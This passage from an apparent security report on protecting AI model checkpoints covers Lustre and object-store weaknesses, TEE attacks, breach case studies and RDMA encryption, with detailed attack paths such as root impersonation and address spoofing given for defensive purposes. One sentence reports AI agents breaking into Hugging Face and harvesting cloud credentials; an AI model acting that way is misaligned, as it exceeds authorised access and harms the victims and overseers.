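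Some evidence supports the objection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by eavesdropping on memory and PCIe connections. Encryption has since made this harder, but two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that encryption can fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and uses these repetitions to work out secrets. Battering RAM lets an attacker extract secrets by making several addresses point to the same place in memory.

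Neither attack requires access to NVLink, but both weaken what protects it. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract a key that Intel's TDX uses to prove that a machine is genuine. An attacker with that key could pass off an unprotected machine as protected, and a customer might then send it a model. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the protected processor, which makes the processor a weak point for the GPU. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the processor does not have to be trusted.

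Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside their products' threat models. AMD has since mitigated some weaknesses in memory protection, but a full fix would need a new encryption circuit inside the processor. An older Intel technology for consumer processors resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

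An attacker still has to open the server and install the interposer. A developer with its own guarded data centre can make that difficult, and may notice when a server goes offline for a few minutes. The danger is greater for a developer that rents servers, because the operator's staff have physical access to them and are among the people confidential computing is supposed to keep out. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run. This would help a customer who trusts the organisation but worries that machines elsewhere are being passed off as genuine.

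## Lustre: a file system that trusts its clients

Encrypted links between accelerators don't protect a model once the training job saves it. Many jobs save their checkpoints to Lustre, one of the most common parallel file systems in supercomputing and AI. Unlike an NVMe over Fabrics target, Lustre's servers check file permissions, but by default they rely on the client machine to identify the user. Someone with administrator rights on a single compute node may therefore be able to read, change or delete every user's checkpoints.

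### How a job opens a checkpoint

A Lustre file system has three main parts. The clients are the compute nodes that use it, and each runs Lustre software inside its Linux kernel. Metadata servers store file names, owners, permissions and the location of each file's contents. Object storage servers hold the contents, and Lustre can spread a large file over many of them. The Sanger Institute (2017), a British genomics centre, typically had one to four metadata volumes on two servers and might have 64 storage volumes on eight servers.

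Suppose a training job that runs under user number 5001 wants to load one shard of a checkpoint:

1. The job asks Linux on its own node to open the file.
2. The Lustre client on that node sends a request to a metadata server. As Gouge (2015), in *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration*, explains, the request includes the user number and group number, and the user never logs in to the server.
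3. The metadata server looks up the other groups that user 5001 belongs to. It keeps the answer for five minutes by default, according to Lustre's *Programming Interfaces*.
4. The server compares the user and groups with the file's owner and permissions. If they allow access, it tells the client which storage servers hold the pieces.
5. The client fetches the pieces directly from those servers, several at a time.

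### Where the user's identity comes from

The second step is the weak point because Linux on the client decides which user number goes into the request, and the metadata server can't independently confirm it. An ordinary user can't change their number, but the administrator account, called root, can start a program under any number with one command. If root on a compute node starts a program as user 6001, the server gives that program access to user 6001's files. An attacker can find the right number in a directory listing, which shows who owns each checkpoint.

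Lustre's operations manual gives the default security setting as "null", which provides no protection for requests or data. The Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* warns that root on any client can read, modify or delete any file unless the operator restricts root access.

Other network file systems have the same weakness. NFS is an older and very widespread protocol for sharing files, and Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* says that anyone with root on a client can easily defeat its default authentication method. Lustre's developers knew about the problem early on. *Architecture Security*, an old design document on the Lustre Wiki, notes that a compromised client could steal users' passwords and make strong security useless.

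Impersonation also makes the logs misleading. Lustre can log each attempt to open a file, including refused ones, with the user number and the client's network address, but an administrator has to turn this on. After an attack, the log would show the impersonated user's number, so the network address would be the better clue.

### Root squashing

The simplest protection is root squashing, which replaces user ID 0 (root) with the ID of an account that has few rights, usually 65534 ("nobody"). Root on a compute node then can't open files that only root may read.

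Root squashing doesn't prevent root from switching to another user before opening a file, and Lustre's manual says it does not stop people from accessing other users' files. Most checkpoints belong to a researcher's account or a service account, so root squashing does little to protect them. It mainly protects system files and any other files the operator has deliberately assigned to root.

AWS and Google Cloud both leave root squashing off by default in their managed Lustre services (AWS, *Lustre root squash*; Google Cloud, *IP-based access control*). Google describes the feature as best effort and not a security guarantee. It tells customers to rely mainly on firewall rules and to let only trusted virtual machines reach the file system. It also recommends disabling a network setting that would let one machine impersonate another's IP address, because Google's exceptions to root squashing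 depend on those addresses.

### Node maps

A node map, which is a named group of clients with its own rules, gives the operator much more control. Lustre normally assigns each client to a group by its network address when the client connects. The feature began as a way to let several sites with conflicting user IDs share one file system. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) calls it the core mechanism for isolation today.

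For checkpoints, two of its functions matter most. The first confines a group of clients to a subdirectory, which Lustre calls a fileset. Clients in team A's group see `/teamA` as if it were the whole file system and have no path to team B's files. Since version 2.17, a group can have up to 255 additional subdirectories, and the operator can make each one read-only. A developer could use this to let evaluation jobs load old milestones but not alter them.

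The second function translates user numbers. Since version 2.17, Lustre can add a fixed offset to every user number from a group. If team A's offset is 100,000, a program that runs as user 6001 on one of team A's nodes reaches the server as user 106,001. Lustre does not allow the offset ranges of two groups to overlap, so someone with root on team A's node can't produce a number that belongs to team B, but can still impersonate anyone in team A.

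Node maps are off until an administrator activates them for the whole file system. Once they are active, Lustre puts clients that match no group into a default group. Unless the administrator changes the settings, every user in that group, including root, becomes "nobody", who can still read any checkpoint whose permissions are open to everyone. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) recommends preventing the default group from mounting the file system at all.

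The configuration is easy to get wrong. In the Lustre Collective's example, the setup commands for the first customer include one to refuse users without a mapping, but it names the second customer. Changes can also take ten seconds or more to reach all servers.

The setting that refuses new mounts does not affect clients that are already connected. An operator who discovers an intruder on one of them can use a separate ban, also new in 2.17, that makes the servers reject further requests from a given address. The ban does not shut the node down, so the evidence in its memory stays intact.

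### Taking another node's address

Node maps rely on clients' network addresses, and Buisson (2019) warns in *Lustre & Security* that a malicious user with root on a client may change its Lustre address. If team A's node takes an address from team B's range, the servers will show it team B's directory. Taking an address from the administrators' group would be worse, because that group has the full access that Lustre's servers and administrative machines need.

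InfiniBand doesn't automatically prevent this. The subnet manager controls the hardware's local addresses, but Lustre normally identifies an InfiniBand client by an IP address that the client's operating system sets. An operator can put each customer in a separate partition, or in a separate virtual network (VLAN) on Ethernet, and accept each customer's address range only from that customer's network.

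The Lustre Collective's example uses VLANs in this way. Each customer has a VLAN and a range of addresses, and the storage servers connect to every VLAN. A root user on a customer's node can change its address but can't move the node to another VLAN, as long as the switches are configured correctly and the customer can't reconfigure them.

Lustre can also require each client to report a fingerprint of its SELinux policy, a set of Linux rules that limits what programs may do. This catches misconfigured nodes, but it is weaker against an attacker with full control of a node, who could probably send the expected fingerprint.

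### Kerberos and shared-secret keys

Lustre supports two methods of strong authentication, Kerberos and shared-secret keys. With Kerberos, a central server issues temporary proofs of identity, called tickets, to machines and users. Shared-secret keys are simpler and need no central server. The operator creates a key file and copies it to the servers and the permitted clients.

Both offer several levels of protection. Each row of the table includes the protections above it.

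| Protection | Kerberos setting | Shared-secret key setting |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticates the connection | krb5n | skn |
| Reveals tampering with requests | krb5a (headers only) | ska |
| Reveals tampering with file contents | krb5i | ski |
| Encrypts requests and file contents | krb5p | skpi |

An operator can choose a different level for each network. In an example from Lustre's manual, the operator encrypts traffic on one network but uses ska for speed on two others that it considers physically secure, one of which is InfiniBand. A checkpoint sent over either of those two would travel in plaintext.

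Of the two, only Kerberos deals with false user numbers, because it requires a ticket for every user. Root on a node can't act as user 6001 without that user's ticket. But the client caches active users' tickets where root can read them, so an attacker with root can still impersonate anyone with a valid ticket on that node. The manual describes a shortcut in which all clients share one machine credential, and warns that one compromised client then makes all of them insecure.

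Many sites don't use Kerberos. Buisson (2018) gives two reasons: a site may not use it for its other systems, and supplying credentials to virtual machines and containers is complicated. A training job that runs for weeks also needs some way to renew its ticket, because an ordinary ticket expires before the job ends.

*Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023) points out that shared-secret keys authenticate machines but not users. Their main benefit is to make node maps trustworthy. The client sends a hash of its group's name. The server works out the group from the client's address and uses that group's key to check the message. A node that has taken team B's address but holds only team A's key fails this check.

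A root user on a client can read the key, but copying it to another machine doesn't help much because the servers accept it only from addresses in the right group. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) describes a new method that identifies a client by its key alone. This is much more convenient when jobs move between nodes, and it could let containers from several customers share one node. But a stolen key would work from any machine that can reach the servers, unless the operator has banned that machine's address. The Lustre Collective lists the method among the improvements for version 2.18 or later.

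Withdrawing a key does not end existing sessions, which last up to seven days by default. The manual suggests a limit of one hour could be reasonable. After a theft, an operator who has kept the default should also ban the node.

### Measured costs of encryption

Encrypting Lustre's traffic in software can be very slow. *SSK configuration* (Roper, 2018) compared two small file systems on Amazon's cloud, each with one metadata server and one storage server, using five clients. With skpi, read speed fell by 81% and write speed by 53%. If a large cluster had the same losses, saving a checkpoint would take about twice as long and loading it about five times as long. Newer processors encrypt faster, so their losses may be smaller. Andreas (2018) replied to Roper by suggesting an encryption accelerator, but noted that it was not quite fast enough for the full speed of InfiniBand.

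Diprose (2022) tested the Kerberos settings with up to 92 processes on 46 small virtual machines and also found krb5p disappointingly slow. The krb5p setting leaves files unencrypted on the storage servers. Diprose preferred to combine Kerberos with client-side encryption.

Client-side encryption, available since version 2.14, encrypts a file before it leaves the client. The servers store the encrypted data and never receive the key. This protects checkpoints on the network as well as in storage. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2020) describes a prototype in which encryption itself reduced speed by 10%. Allocating extra memory for encryption, tested separately, reduced speed by 30%. Buisson proposed reusing memory from a pool to avoid most of that second loss.

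The method has several gaps:

- Once someone has loaded the key on a node, Linux's ordinary permissions are all that separates the decrypted files from other users there. An attacker who can read the kernel's memory can steal the keys in use.
- File sizes, owners, permissions and dates remain visible. File names may too, depending on the version and settings.
- A person without the key can still delete the files if the permissions allow it.
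- The usual encryption mode has no authentication tag. Someone who alters the stored data can't choose the resulting weights precisely, but the damage may go unnoticed unless the developer also signs the checkpoint.
- Backup software can't copy and restore the encrypted files without the key, so the backup system becomes another place that needs it.

### One container escape, seven settings

Suppose teams A and B train on separate nodes but share one Lustre file system. Each team keeps its checkpoints in a directory that only its user ID can read. A third directory holds finished models, and only root can read it. One of team A's jobs runs a malicious package in a container, and the package escapes and gains root on the node.

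An attacker could realistically gain access by escaping from a container. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a critical flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw allowed a malicious container to take over the host.

| Setting | Team A's checkpoints | Team B's checkpoints | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Readable | Readable | Readable |
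| Root squashing | Readable | Readable, by switching to team B's user number | Protected |
| Root squashing and one shared-secret key for the whole cluster | Readable | Readable, in the same way | Protected |
| Node maps with subdirectories, but the node can change its address | Readable | Readable, with one of team B's addresses | Readable, with an administrator's address |
| The same node maps, with a separate key for each team or enforced addresses | Readable | Protected | Protected |
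| Kerberos and root squashing | Readable while team A's ticket is on the node | Protected, unless team B has a ticket there | Protected |
| Default plus client-side encryption, with a separate key for each directory | Readable while the key is loaded | Encrypted, but the attacker can delete them | Encrypted, but the attacker can delete them |

No setting protects team A, because its job needs the checkpoints and the attacker controls the node that runs the job. The settings determine how far the attacker can get beyond that team. In most rows, he can also alter whatever he can read, unless the operator has made the directory read-only.

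The example assumes that each node belongs to one team, but Kubernetes clusters often run containers from several teams on the same node. The node mounts the shared file system, and software places the right directory inside each container. According to the Lustre Collective, isolation then depends entirely on the security of the containers. A client address can belong to only one node map, so the servers can't apply separate rules to two teams on that node. An attacker who escapes a container can reach everything the node has mounted.

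### Other parallel file systems

Several alternatives to Lustre authenticate client machines by default, but most send file contents over the network unencrypted. The table describes recent versions. Defaults change, so operators should check the documentation for the version they run.

| File system | How clients authenticate | Can it encrypt traffic? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre | Kerberos or shared-secret keys | Yes | No authentication or encryption |
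| BeeGFS | One secret file, which all machines share | Management traffic, but not file contents | The secret is required |
| IBM Storage Scale | Cryptographic keys for each cluster | Yes | Authentication without encryption |
| Ceph | A secret key for each client | Yes | Authentication on, file contents unencrypted |
| DeepSeek's 3FS | A token for each user | No built-in method described | Unencrypted RDMA |

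An authenticated machine can still report false user numbers. BeeGFS, Storage Scale and Ceph's file system also generally accept the user number that an approved client reports. With Ceph, the operator can limit a client's key to one directory, which has much the same effect as a Lustre node map.

*Multicluster UID Mapping*, an administrator's question (Raimbach, 2014), shows the problem in Storage Scale, then called GPFS. A second cluster mounted a file system remotely. The file system's owner had mapped that cluster's root to user number 99, which kept remote root users out, but Raimbach was still concerned because people he didn't trust sometimes had root on the second cluster.

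Ceph also had a serious flaw in the permission check itself. On nodes that used the ceph-fuse client, CVE-2025-52555 let an ordinary user gain access to a directory owned by root by changing its permissions, without faking a user ID. Updates have since fixed the flaw.

3FS was built for AI training and uses RDMA as its main transport. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* reports that 180 storage servers running 3FS delivered a combined 6.6 tebibytes per second, enough to read a Llama 3 405B checkpoint in under a second. The paper doesn't describe any authentication or encryption in 3FS, so operators should assume that RDMA's weaknesses apply to it unless the network protects against them.

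### "Only managed nodes can mount it"

Operators often defend Lustre's default design by saying that only machines they manage can mount the file system, and that ordinary users don't have root on those machines. Buisson accepts this as a valid way to separate customers: if users can't become root, the servers can trust the clients' addresses. Permission checks on the metadata server then work about as well as they do on a single computer.

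The defence is strongest for a developer that owns its cluster, gives root to very few people and keeps other machines off the storage network. The defence also depends on fast security updates, because compute nodes usually run copies of the same system image, and a flaw that gives a user root on one node probably works on thousands of others.

The assumption that clients can be trusted fails outright when customers rent whole servers or have root in virtual machines that mount a shared file system directly. It also fails after a container escape, or if someone connects an unmanaged laptop to a port that can reach the storage servers. The operator's own staff are a risk too. Under the default settings, an engineer who needs root to replace drivers on compute nodes can read every checkpoint, and may do so under a colleague's user ID.

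A developer with a single team and its own cluster may reasonably decide against encrypting Lustre's traffic to avoid slowing training. There is less reason to leave out node maps, which should slow training very little because Lustre assigns a client to its group only when the client connects. A shared cluster should confine each group of nodes to its own directories, refuse unknown clients and use a separate key for each group. The skn setting, which authenticates the connection but doesn't encrypt the data, is enough to stop one group's nodes from posing as another's just by changing their addresses.

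## Object stores: open interfaces and stolen credentials

A Lustre server relies on the client machine to identify the user, whereas an object store checks a credential sent with each request. Someone with root on a compute node therefore can't pose as another team to an object store by changing a user ID. But a valid credential normally works from any machine that can reach the store, so anyone who copies a team's credential may be able to download its checkpoints from another country.

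### How an object store authorises a request

Object stores keep data in containers called buckets. The best-known object store is Amazon's S3, and many others accept the same kinds of request, including some that run inside private clusters. An S3 access key consists of a public identifier and a secret. A program that loads one shard of a checkpoint uses them like this:

1. The program writes a request that names the operation (GET), the bucket, the object and the current time.
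2. It uses the secret to calculate a signature over the request, then sends the request, the signature and the public identifier. The secret stays on the machine.
3. The store looks up the identifier, repeats the calculation and compares the two signatures. It also rejects requests whose time is more than 15 minutes off, which limits replays.
4. The store looks up the rules for the key's owner and for the bucket. If a rule allows the operation and none forbids it, the store returns the object.

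Some stores use a bearer token instead, which the program sends in full with every request. Anyone who sees the token can use it, as with an R_Key, so the connection needs TLS.

An administrator can attach rules to a user or a bucket. The rules on a bucket, called a bucket policy, state who may do what with which objects and can set conditions, such as the network a request must come from.

An access key works until someone disables it. A role is safer because its credentials expire. A program authorized to use the role requests temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 12 hours on Amazon's cloud. On a rented machine, the cloud provider usually supplies them automatically, so the developer doesn't have to store credentials in a file, but an intruder who controls the machine can usually request them too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing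 models, harvested cloud credentials from a machine they controlled and reached some internal datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A signed link is a web address containing a request that someone has signed in advance. Anyone who has the link can use it without an account. S3's links last at most seven days, but Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a kind with no maximum lifetime.

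### What changes compared with file permissions

A file system stores an owner and permissions for each file. In an object store, one access rule usually covers a whole bucket, or every object whose name begins with the same text. This is convenient for a checkpoint of 27,000 files, but one mistake in the rule can expose all of them.

Saving an object under an existing name replaces the old object, so anyone with permission to save new checkpoints can normally overwrite old ones too, unless the operator adds restrictions.

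An object store authorises every request separately, so an operator who discovers a theft can disable the key and soon stop the thief from fetching anything else. A Lustre session, by contrast, can continue for days after an operator withdraws its key.

However, the thief may already have finished copying the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B weights take about 11 minutes to download. Cloud object stores usually accept requests from the internet, so the thief doesn't need access to the training cluster. Encryption at rest won't stop the thief if the store holds the key, because the store decrypts the data for any request that passes its access checks.

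### Microsoft's link, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a signed link on GitHub so that others could download their image-recognition models. The cloud security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 and described it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The link gave access to the entire storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data, about as much as 47 copies of the Llama 3 405B weights.

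The private data included backups of two employees' workstations. These contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

An administrator who inspected the account would have seen that it was private. To create this type of link, the user's browser downloads the account's main key and calculates the signature locally. Azure keeps no record of the link, so administrators can't list existing links. To cancel one, they have to replace the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with it.

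The first link expired on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone replaced it with one set to expire on 6 October 2051. A new link was necessary because the signature covers the expiry date. Somebody probably noticed that downloads had stopped working and chose a date that would prevent it from happening again.

Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later. A version of the link had been public for almost three years, though Wiz does not say whether the first version gave the same broad access.

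The link also allowed anyone to delete or overwrite files. The instructions on GitHub told users to download a model and load it with a script, and the models were stored in pickle, a format that can run code when a file is loaded. An attacker could have replaced the models with malicious copies and taken over the computers of people who followed Microsoft's instructions. Wiz does not report that anyone did so. Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

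Azure can log the use of such links, but administrators have to turn logging on for each storage account, and busy accounts cost more to log. Without those logs, it would be hard to tell who had used the link and what they had copied.

Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders. This would have been the best remedy here, because even a badly configured link could then have exposed only material meant for sharing. Azure's more restrictive links, which expire within seven days and are tied to an identified user, suit private exchanges better than a public download page.

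### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and offers tools for training and testing models. In October 2026, intruders reached its customers' data twice. The table gives Fireworks' dates as reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) and *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

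| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers unauthorised use of its internal credentials and begins containment |
| 7 October | It starts to notify customers |
| 9 October | It publishes its first bulletin |
| 23 October | Attackers hit a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines |
| 24 October | An intruder uses the provider to reach those machines and runs an unauthorised workload. Fireworks detects this the same day |
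| 9 November | Fireworks discloses that the breaches also affected billing information, datasets and incomplete model weights |

In the first intrusion, the attacker read environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, used in customers' evaluation jobs. Customers had stored access keys and tokens in these variables. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) notes that Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first obtained the company's internal credentials.

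The first bulletin reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. A month later, Fireworks confirmed that the attacker had reached some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links these findings to the early October intrusion. It also cites an unnamed source as saying that the later intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. An early report of "no evidence" is provisional, because investigators may not yet have examined the relevant logs.

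"Incomplete" weights could mean a checkpoint saved partway through training or only some of a finished model's shards, and either may be useful to a thief.

Fireworks attributes the activity to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to language models. Google's security researchers have seen this practice, known as LLMjacking, cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. The group may therefore have wanted tokens more than weights, and simply found that the weights were accessible too.

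### How the breach reached customers' own storage

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key to a bucket of records from Cursor's coding agents. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, blames Fireworks for exposing the key. The attacker used the key to copy data from the bucket, but couldn't use it to alter the records because it was read-only.

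But a few of the records contained other credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to enter some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used one of those to place malicious copies of a popular extension, Anthropic's Claude Code, in the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

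So a read-only key had led to write access on a different system. The same could happen with a training bucket, because job logs and configuration files are often stored beside the checkpoints and may contain keys.

Uber had built a cloud environment for its supplier Fireworks to use. On 7 October, someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off, according to David. Fireworks had begun containment the day before, but Uber learned of the problem only on 9 October and then cut the connection. A supplier usually can't cancel a credential that a customer issued to it, so it has to warn the customer quickly.

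Notion, which stores documents for its customers, waited longer. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first warned it on 2 November that someone had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which data was affected, including transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI. Notion had deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November, but the data had already been stolen.

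David cautions that the public statements do not confirm that one intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

### NVIDIA AIStore: requests that need no credential

The attackers in the Fireworks case needed credentials, but a flaw in an object store's software can let attackers in without them. AIStore is NVIDIA's open-source object store for AI training data, which operators can run on their own servers. Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes three flaws in AIStore that NVIDIA disclosed on 24 November 2026.

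The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-65175, affects the functions that control storage nodes. A storage node did not properly check who was calling these functions, so an attacker could call them through an exposed interface without logging in. This could expose or alter data, or cause loss of service. For a training cluster, this could mean stolen checkpoints or a run that can't restart because its checkpoints are gone.

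The other two flaws let an attacker place files outside the area meant for stored objects. AIStore keeps each object as a file on a storage node's disk and turns the object's name into the file's path. In many operating systems, two dots in a path mean "go up one directory". If AIStore doesn't check for them, someone can request a copy to a destination such as `../../startup/script`, and AIStore will write the file among the server's own files. If the server later runs that file, the attacker controls the server.

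CVE-2026-100985 is an error of this type in the check on a copy's destination. CVE-2026-100986 also lets an attacker add files outside the storage area. Neither requires a login, and both could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges, or read and change data. An attacker who controls a storage node can bypass the store's access rules to reach the objects on its disks.

It is unclear whether anyone has exploited the November flaws. Operators should compare their version with NVIDIA's bulletin and check which networks can reach their storage nodes.

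AIStore has had similar problems before. In November 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA AIStore AuthN Hard-coded Credentials Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reported that AIStore's login component had credentials written into its code that let an attacker bypass authentication. NVIDIA had known of the flaw since August and issued an update.

NVIDIA disclosed another authentication bypass in July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24270* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24270* (2026) lists versions up to 4.4 as affected. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24270* (2026) had no record of attacks using it as of 12 November.

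With three sets of authentication flaws in just over a year, an operator shouldn't rely on AIStore's login checks alone.

### Which controls would have limited the damage

The table compares five common controls, assuming each was in place and correctly configured before the incident.

| Control | Microsoft's link | Fireworks and its customers | AIStore flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Exposure for days instead of years, but a public download link needs to last longer | Keys copied from evaluation jobs would soon have expired | No effect, because the attacker needs no credential |
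| Separate read and write roles | Would have prevented alteration | Cursor's read-only key prevented changes to the bucket but not copying | No effect if the attacker bypasses the check |
| Private network paths | Unsuitable for a public download | Would have blocked Cursor's key, unless the attacker worked from an approved network | The best protection, because outsiders can't send the request |
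| Immutable versions | Would have preserved the original models | No effect on theft | Useful if a separate system holds the copies |
| Access logs | Could have shown who used the link | Could have shown what the attacker copied | Useful if the attacker can't alter them |

Short-lived credentials work best against a thief who finds an old key in a log or a backup. They are less effective against someone who can use a key immediately, because even an hour is long enough to copy a whole model unless the operator limits outgoing traffic.

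The training job also has to renew its credentials every hour or so for weeks. If a renewal fails, the next save fails, so operators need an alert for failed renewals. An intruder who controls a training node can keep renewing the credentials until operators remove the intruder or disable the role.

A sensible division of permissions would let the training job save new checkpoints and read its own recent ones, while evaluation jobs could only read. Neither should be able to delete a milestone checkpoint. A separate clean-up service could delete old checkpoints, under rules that exclude milestones. Each supplier should have its own key to a bucket that holds only what that supplier needs.

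Permission to save objects usually includes permission to overwrite them. Versioning addresses this by keeping the old version when someone saves an object under an existing name. A retention lock prevents that version from being deleted until a set date, even by administrators under the strictest settings. But a program that requests an object by name normally gets the newest version, which may be the attacker's, so the loader has to request a specific version or check a signature on the checkpoint.

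Retention locks also conflict with the advice to keep few copies, so developers should lock only the milestones.

An operator who opens a private connection to a bucket also has to close the public route, because a stolen key will still work from the internet if the bucket accepts requests from there. A bucket policy can do this by refusing every request that doesn't come through the private connection. This makes it harder to share data with suppliers and other sites, and Cursor says it has expanded such restrictions only "where possible". The inconvenience is probably worth accepting for a bucket that holds the weights of an unreleased model.

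Log alerts need to cover more than failed logins, because most requests from a careful thief would come with valid credentials, as the requests to Uber's environment did. Alerts could flag a new network address, an unusual amount of data, or an evaluation key that suddenly reads every shard of an old checkpoint.

Storage logs for checkpoints are large but manageable. Loading a checkpoint of 27,000 files creates at least 27,000 log entries, so 190 such loads a day would create about 5 million. The operator should send the logs to a separate account that the storage administrators can't change, since an attacker who steals an administrator's credentials might otherwise delete the record of the theft.

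## Encrypting RDMA and storage at full network speed

Access logs can reveal that a checkpoint was stolen, and encryption can make the stolen copy useless. Most of the networks and storage systems described so far encrypt little by default, partly because encryption used to slow them down badly. Recent network adapters can encrypt Ethernet traffic with hardly any loss of speed, but NVIDIA's product documents list no equivalent for native InfiniBand. Speed is less of an obstacle for stored data, where protection depends mostly on who can get the key.

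### Why TLS does not suit RDMA

TLS normally runs on the server's processor, which RDMA leaves out of the transfer. An application can encrypt its data before sending it, but the processor at the other end has to decrypt the data after it arrives in memory. Taranov and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect against replayed packets. The receiving adapter doesn't have the key, so it can't distinguish a repeated packet from a genuine one.

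Processors are also too slow to encrypt traffic at full network speed. Heer and colleagues found that a 16-core server processor, even with built-in AES instructions, could encrypt only a small fraction of the traffic on a 100-gigabit link. The 2025 version of their paper reported about 3.6 gigabytes per second for very large transfers. Some of the delay came from how the test triggered the processor, and newer processors are faster, but an 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes per second.

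The adapter is a better place for encryption, but it has little fast memory. With IPsec, each secure connection needs a 16-byte key and a 16-byte counter, according to Taranov and colleagues, so 100,000 connections would need 3.2 megabytes. Commercial adapters typically have only a few megabytes of on-chip memory, which must also hold other connection data. If a key is not on the chip, the adapter has to fetch it from slower memory while packets keep arriving. A research adapter described in *SRNIC* (2023) could handle 10,000 connections at full performance from on-chip memory, far more per megabyte than commercial models.

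Packets may also arrive out of order, because Ultra Ethernet can spread one transfer over many paths. TLS numbers its records and relies on TCP to deliver them in sequence, but an Ultra Ethernet adapter must be able to decrypt and check each packet separately. Gao and colleagues' design for message-based protocols handles a similar problem by numbering the records separately within each message and giving every message a unique identity, which prevents replays.

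### Five schemes and their keys

The table compares the main schemes for encrypting data between machines.

| Scheme | Where the keys are | What a tap on the cable can still read | Who else can read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| sRDMA | In both adapters, for each connection or protection domain | Network and RDMA headers | Nobody between the two machines |
| MACsec | In every adapter port and switch port | Ethernet addresses | Every switch on the path |
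| IPsec | In both adapters, for each pair of network addresses | IP addresses | Nobody between the two machines |
| PSP | A device key in the receiving adapter, and a connection key with the sender | IP and UDP headers, and sometimes part of the inner headers | Nobody between the two machines |
| Ultra Ethernet security | In the adapters of every member of a group | Mainly IP and UDP headers | Any group member that can capture the packets |

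In every case, the data is in plaintext in the memory of the sending and receiving machines. Encryption between machines also doesn't stop a program that injects packets from inside the encrypted connection, as NeVerMore showed for IPsec.

Taranov and colleagues designed sRDMA in 2020 as an extension of RDMA. The application gives the adapter a key for each queue pair and chooses whether to authenticate only the headers, authenticate the whole packet, or encrypt the contents as well. Three spare bits in the RDMA header indicate whether a security header follows and how long its tag is.

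To save memory, the application can install one key for a whole protection domain. Each adapter then calculates each connection's key from the domain key, the two port addresses and the two queue pair numbers. The adapter needs to store only one 16-byte key for the domain and a 10-byte counter for each connection.

Taranov and colleagues built a prototype of sRDMA on Broadcom's Stingray PS225, a 25-gigabit network card with eight processor cores and encryption circuits. They report that it reached the link's full speed and added less than 9% to latency. Adapter makers do not appear to have adopted the design.

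**MACsec** encrypts the traffic on each Ethernet cable separately. Each switch decrypts every packet and encrypts it again for the next cable, so MACsec protects against a tap on a cable but not against a compromised switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes MACsec's main use as protecting direct port-to-port connections, which makes it a natural choice for cables between buildings.

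The switches can read the packets, so they can still monitor traffic and add up gradients. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, which is less than 1% of a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, show how a DPU could add MACsec to RoCE traffic without any changes to the application. However, the DPU runs the RDMA protocol in software, so the design is better evidence of compatibility than of speed.

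IPsec encrypts packets between two network addresses, so switches forward them without reading the contents. Mellanox offered it for RoCE on the ConnectX-6 Dx adapter from 2020. IPsec adds 32 bytes to each packet, compared with 16 for sRDMA.

With IPsec turned on, NVIDIA's BlueField-2 card can carry RoCE traffic at nearly 86 gigabits per second. Heer and colleagues wanted to test the newer BlueField-3 but couldn't get IPsec to work. NVIDIA's documented method required a modified version of strongSwan, a program that negotiates IPsec keys, and they couldn't build it. They asked for help on NVIDIA's forum, where they were only referred to paid support.

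**PSP.** Google created PSP so that an adapter would not have to store a key for every incoming connection. It works like this:

1. The receiving adapter generates a random device key, which software on the machine cannot read.
2. For each new connection, the adapter chooses an index number and calculates a connection key from the device key and that number.
3. The receiving machine sends the connection key and the index number to the sender over a channel that is already secure.
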